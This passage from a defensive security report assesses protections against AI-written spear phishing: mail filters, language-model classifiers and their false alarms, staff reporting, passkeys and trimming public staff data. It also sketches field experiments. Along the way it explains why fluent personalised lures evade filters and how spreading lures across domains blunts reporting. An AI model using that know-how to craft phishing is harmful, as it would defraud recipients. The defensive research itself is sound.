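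Researchers should count how many people check a request by phoning a known number or visiting the real website, as well as counting clicks, submissions and reports. They should also send genuine personalised emails, because training that made people ignore real invitations and requests from colleagues would lower the click rate on lures, and researchers could not detect that harm from the click rate alone.

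## Testing filters, reporting, authentication and reduced public data

Training depends on people recognising a lure, which is hardest when the lure fits their work. Four other defences can help even when the recipient believes the email. A filter can stop the email from arriving, and a colleague's report can prompt the security team to remove it. Some login methods don't work on a fake site, and publishing less about staff gives an attacker less to write about. Embedded experiments are usually run with these defences switched off or end before the defences would take effect, so their click rates are a poor guide to how many attacks would succeed against an organisation with these defences in place.

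### Ordinary filters

One of the two main ways mail systems check incoming email is authentication. They use the standards SPF, DKIM and DMARC to check whether a server has permission to send email for the domain in the sender's address. This stops attackers from forging a bank's real address, but not from sending email from a domain they register themselves. *PiMRef* (Liu, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 10 percent of the emails in one public phishing collection forged the sender's address.

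The second kind of check covers the wording, formatting and links, along with the sender's reputation. It depends partly on how the attacker writes, and fluent personalised text contains few signs of phishing for it to detect. Czybik and colleagues ran their lures through the German university's commercial filter, which flagged 1 of 3,949.

That result may exaggerate how weak filters are. The sending domains had no history of attacks, and the links led to a harmless training page, so a filter that followed the links would have found nothing wrong. A real campaign with a fake login page leaves more evidence for filters to detect.

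Liu and colleagues compared several detectors on 14,672 lures that language models had written from the public profiles of 681 researchers. They measured false alarms on 2,103 legitimate emails:

| Detector | Lures caught | Legitimate emails flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SpamAssassin, a widely used filter | 22 (0.15%) | 17 (0.8%) |
| Rspamd, another widely used filter | 42 (0.3%) | 83 (3.9%) |
| GPT-4 as a judge | 11,150 (76.0%) | 208 (9.9%) |
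| HelpHed, a trained classifier | 14,132 (96.3%) | 308 (14.6%) |
| Identity check | 12,678 (86.4%) | 25 (1.2%) |

The two standard filters, with their default settings, were more likely to flag a legitimate email than a lure. As in the German test, the filters had no attack history to use, because the researchers never sent the lures and the links were placeholders. HelpHed caught the most lures but would have flagged about one legitimate email in seven.

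The identity check is the researchers' own tool. It works out which organisation the sender claims to represent, looks up that organisation's real email domains, and raises an alarm if the email comes from a different domain and asks the recipient to do something. It depends much less on wording, because a model can rewrite the invitation in any style without changing the domain it comes from.

The test suited this method, however, because the researchers first discarded 5,758 generated emails, 28 percent of the total, for impersonating organisations that don't exist. An email from an invented institute with its own domain may contain no contradiction for the tool to find. The tool also can't catch an email sent from a hijacked account at the real organisation, or one whose sender is vague about who they are.

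The identity check flagged 250 of the 90,155 legitimate emails in a larger collection, or 0.28 percent. Some were newsletters that a company had sent through an outside service. Most of the collection dates from the 2000s, so organisations that now send more of their email this way might see more false alarms.

### Language models as filters

Heiding and colleagues got the most encouraging result for a language model when they asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, to rate how suspicious each of 381 emails was. It flagged 353 of the 363 phishing emails (97.25 percent) and none of the 18 legitimate ones. All ten misses were ordinary phishing emails from online databases. The model caught all 301 AI-written phishing emails, but the researchers had generated them with the same tool and instructions, so the test covered one style of AI-written attack.

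GPT-4o did far worse on the same emails. It caught only 15 percent of the AI-written lures from the volunteer experiment and flagged 2 of the 18 legitimate emails.

Eighteen emails are too few to show that false alarms are rare. If the true false-alarm rate is *f*, the chance of 18 correct results in a row is (1 − f)¹⁸. Setting that chance at 5 percent gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

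f = 1 − 0.05^(1/18) ≈ 0.153, or about 15 percent

Even a much lower rate can overwhelm a security team. Suppose an organisation receives 10,000 legitimate emails and 50 phishing emails, and the model catches 97.25 percent of the phishing:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Phishing caught | Share of alarms that are phishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 49 | 83% |
| 1% | 100 | 49 | 33% |
| 15% | 1,500 | 49 | 3% |

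At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, two-thirds of the alarms are false. If someone spends a minute on each, the 100 false alarms take an hour and 40 minutes. Heiding and colleagues put the cost of the screening itself at $3 to $9 per 1,000 emails. A test would need about 300 legitimate emails with no false alarms to show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 percent, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1 percent.

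False alarms remain the harder problem with newer models. In *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues (2025) tested three models on about 170 legitimate emails in English. Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 2.4 percent as phishing, GPT-4o 10.0 percent and Grok-3 24.1 percent. When the researchers translated the emails into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi, Claude Sonnet 4's average false-alarm rate rose to 24.1 percent. An international organisation therefore can't rely on a test done only in English.

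How well a language model filters phishing depends as much on its instructions as on which model is used. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) tested 11 models on 1,000 phishing emails and 1,000 legitimate ones, all AI-written. Averaged over six ordinary sets of instructions, false alarm rates ranged from 9.8 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 81.2 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.2 caught 94.7 percent of the phishing emails but blocked 51.7 percent of the legitimate ones. With its best instructions, it still caught 93.4 percent of the phishing emails, and its false alarm rate fell to 2.0 percent.

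That 2.0 percent may be optimistic, because Litvak chose each model's best instructions using results on the same emails. One successful set of instructions had models check whether the links matched the sender's domain. The links matched in 98.4 percent of the legitimate emails, but real colleagues often link to outside services, such as shared documents or video meetings. On 100 extra legitimate emails with such links, GPT-4o-mini blocked 72 percent and Grok 4.1 Fast blocked 89 percent.

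*JEV vs. LLMs* (Malik, Ahmad and Khalid, 2026) tested newer but inexpensive systems on 1,500 emails. The most accurate caught 98 percent of the phishing, but its published rates imply that it flagged about 290 of 760 legitimate emails, or 38 percent. The systems were given only details such as the sender, subject line and number of spelling errors, and nobody has documented how the emails were labelled. The test is therefore weak evidence of how well these systems would classify full personalised messages.

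More context may help a model detect phishing. *User-Centric Phishing Detection* (2026) describes a system that retrieves the recipient's earlier legitimate emails and looks up the reputation of links before the model classifies an email. This context could help when a sender is unusual for one person but familiar to another.

An embedded experiment can test a filter without losing any lures if the mail system records whether the filter would have blocked each one, then delivers them all. Clicks on lures that the filter would have passed show how well the attack works with the filter on, and clicks on the rest show what the filter prevents. To count false alarms, the security team can run the same filter on a week of ordinary email and give the researchers only the totals.

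### Reports from staff

One early report can protect other recipients if the security team can find the related emails. In the 15-month trial by Lain and colleagues, the company found related emails for hundreds of real campaigns. Individually written lures are harder to link unless they share a sender, domain or other feature.

The German lures came from a limited set of invented senders, and each link used its sender's domain. Czybik and colleagues say the sender names alone could have been a reliable signal for filtering. Because the lures went out over two weeks, blocking their senders on the first day could have stopped most of them.

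The value of a report therefore depends on how many lures share a sender or domain. Suppose that 10 percent of recipients report a lure and that a tenth of those reports arrive within five minutes, so that 1 percent of recipients report it that early. The chance of at least one early report among *n* recipients is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. For a campaign of 1,000 personalised lures:

| Lures sharing a domain | Domains needed | Chance of an early report about a given domain |
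|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 10 | 63% |
| 10 | 100 | 10% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1% |

In the last row, where each lure has its own domain, even an early report protects nobody else unless the lures share something besides a domain. But separate domains would also remove much of the advantage the attacker gains from automation. At Heiding and colleagues' price of $1 per domain, a personalised lure would cost about $1.03 instead of four cents. With the German click rate of 10.4 percent, the cost per click would rise from about 39 cents to $10. The attacker could avoid that expense by using hijacked accounts, but would first have to obtain them.

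The calculation assumes that people report personalised lures as often as generic ones. In the survey by Francia and colleagues, participants were less likely to say they would report the more personalised emails, so the real chances may be lower. Rozema and Davis examined whether reports came before clicks for lures that many people received, and the German staff were told to delete suspicious emails, not report them. Reporting therefore remains largely untested against individually written lures.

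To test reporting, researchers could randomly vary how many lures share a domain. When the first report arrives, the security team would search for related emails as it would in a real attack, without knowing which senders belong to the experiment. The researchers would record which lures the team found and when, but leave them in place. Counting the clicks on each lure after the team found it would show how many the response could have prevented. The researchers should also count the legitimate emails the team would have removed by mistake.

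### Logins that don't work on a fake site

A passkey replaces a password with a pair of cryptographic keys. The user's phone or computer creates the pair, keeps the private key and gives the public key to the website. It also stores the website's address with the passkey. A login then works like this:

1. The website sends the browser a random number.
2. The browser looks for a passkey that belongs to the address it is actually connected to.
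3. The user unlocks the device, which signs the random number and details of the address with the private key.
4. The website checks the signature with the public key.

Passkey login fails on a fake page because the browser finds no passkey for that address, even if it looks almost identical to the real one. A more persuasive email doesn't change this, since the browser compares the addresses regardless of what the user believes. The user has no secret to type in, and the attacker can't get a usable signature by relaying a random number from the real site. A hardware key, a small device that plugs into a computer or connects wirelessly, can provide the same protection.

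One-time codes don't have this protection. People can type a code from a text message or an app into any page, and a fake page can relay it to the real site before it expires. People can also be tricked into approving a login on their phone that the attacker started. Passkeys lose much of their value if the real site still accepts a password and a code, because the fake page can ask for those instead.

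The field experiments with AI-written lures didn't measure this protection, so the evidence for it comes from how the login works. That is good evidence that it protects against fake login pages, but it doesn't show how many people would end up using a weaker login method or how many attacks would use something other than a fake login page.

Many phishing emails don't need a login page at all. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content*, used GPT-5.1 to classify 2.9 million phishing emails from June 2025 to June 2026 by what they asked the recipient to do:

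| Requested action | Share of emails |
|---|---|
| Follow a link | 73.0% |
| Phone or use a messaging service | 13.6% |
| Reply by email | 3.0% |
| Open an attachment | 1.2% |
| Pay in cryptocurrency | 0.4% |
| More than one action | 4.1% |
| No explicit action | 4.7% |

Although 73 percent of the emails asked only for a click, passkeys would stop far fewer, because a link may lead to a fake shop, a payment form or a harmful download instead of a login page. Only 12.9 percent of the emails were mainly about the recipient's account. Attackers can also change their methods if logins become harder to steal. Among emails about invoices, the share asking people to phone or use a messaging service rose from 6.7 percent in 2015 to 46.9 percent in 2025, although the two figures come from different collections.

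The number of emails is also a poor measure of the danger. Messages about internal business, such as a request from a supposed colleague, made up 0.2 percent of the collection, and 60 percent of them asked for a reply. Yet fraudsters often use such messages in business email compromise to obtain payments, and a passkey doesn't stop an employee from paying a false invoice. Malik and colleagues report that the FBI recorded nearly $3.05 billion in losses from this type of fraud in 2025.

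Malware is another way around passkeys, because someone who runs a harmful file may give the attacker access to accounts that are already logged in. An attacker can also persuade a help desk to reset an employee's login. A convincing story can still help with both attacks, so organisations need separate checks on files, payments and account recovery.

An organisation introducing passkeys can turn the rollout into an experiment by randomly choosing which departments get them first. After a simulated attack, the IT department can check which login methods each person who fell for the lure could still use, and report only the total number of accounts an attacker could have entered. Volunteers with test accounts could show how often people switch to a weaker method when a fake page displays a message that their passkey isn't working. The experiment should also include messages that ask for a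 change of bank details but contain no link, to test whether staff confirm such requests by phone.

### Publishing less about staff

Reducing public data limits what the model can find before the attacker writes anything. BIFOLD advises organisations and individuals to make personal information harder to link online. Czybik and colleagues likewise recommend removing unnecessary details, but accept that universities and public bodies often have to publish names, roles and email addresses.

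Their own results don't show that removing some details helps, since people with the longest profiles clicked least on the model's personalised lures. This is a reason to doubt that less information always means less risk, but profile length may not have caused the difference, so the result doesn't justify publishing more.

Hiding people from search might protect them more than shortening their profiles. Among people with a web presence, personalised lures got 4.5 more clicks per 100 delivered emails than generic ones. If the university could have hidden all 4,010 of these people from the search, an attacker sending one lure to each would have lost up to about 180 clicks. The German system searched for email addresses, so separating the addresses from the biographies might have hidden some people from it, but an attacker who searched by name could still find them.

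The facts academics most need to publish may be enough for a personalised lure. In the test set that Liu and colleagues built from researchers' profiles, 98 percent of the lures mentioned the person's research area and 54 percent mentioned a specific publication. Employers can't control some other information, such as the Instagram posts used in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*. An organisation could start by removing details that few outsiders need. The survey by Francia and colleagues suggests current projects and coworkers' names, since only the emails that included both were clearly more tempting than the least personalised ones.

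Researchers can test whether reducing public data lowers the click rate before an organisation deletes anything. They would build a profile of each person from all the public information they find, then withhold from the model the facts that the organisation could realistically remove for a randomly chosen half of the people. The same model would write the phishing messages for both groups. If withholding the facts cut the click rate from 10.4 to 8 percent, an experiment with about 2,300 people per group would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

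In a second experiment, researchers could remove the details from a random half of staff pages, with those people's permission, wait for search engines to update, and then run the whole attack from the beginning. People whom the search no longer finds should stay in the analysis and receive a generic lure, because making them harder to find is part of the defence. If the benefit were smaller than in the first experiment, a likely reason would be that the deleted facts still appear elsewhere on the web.
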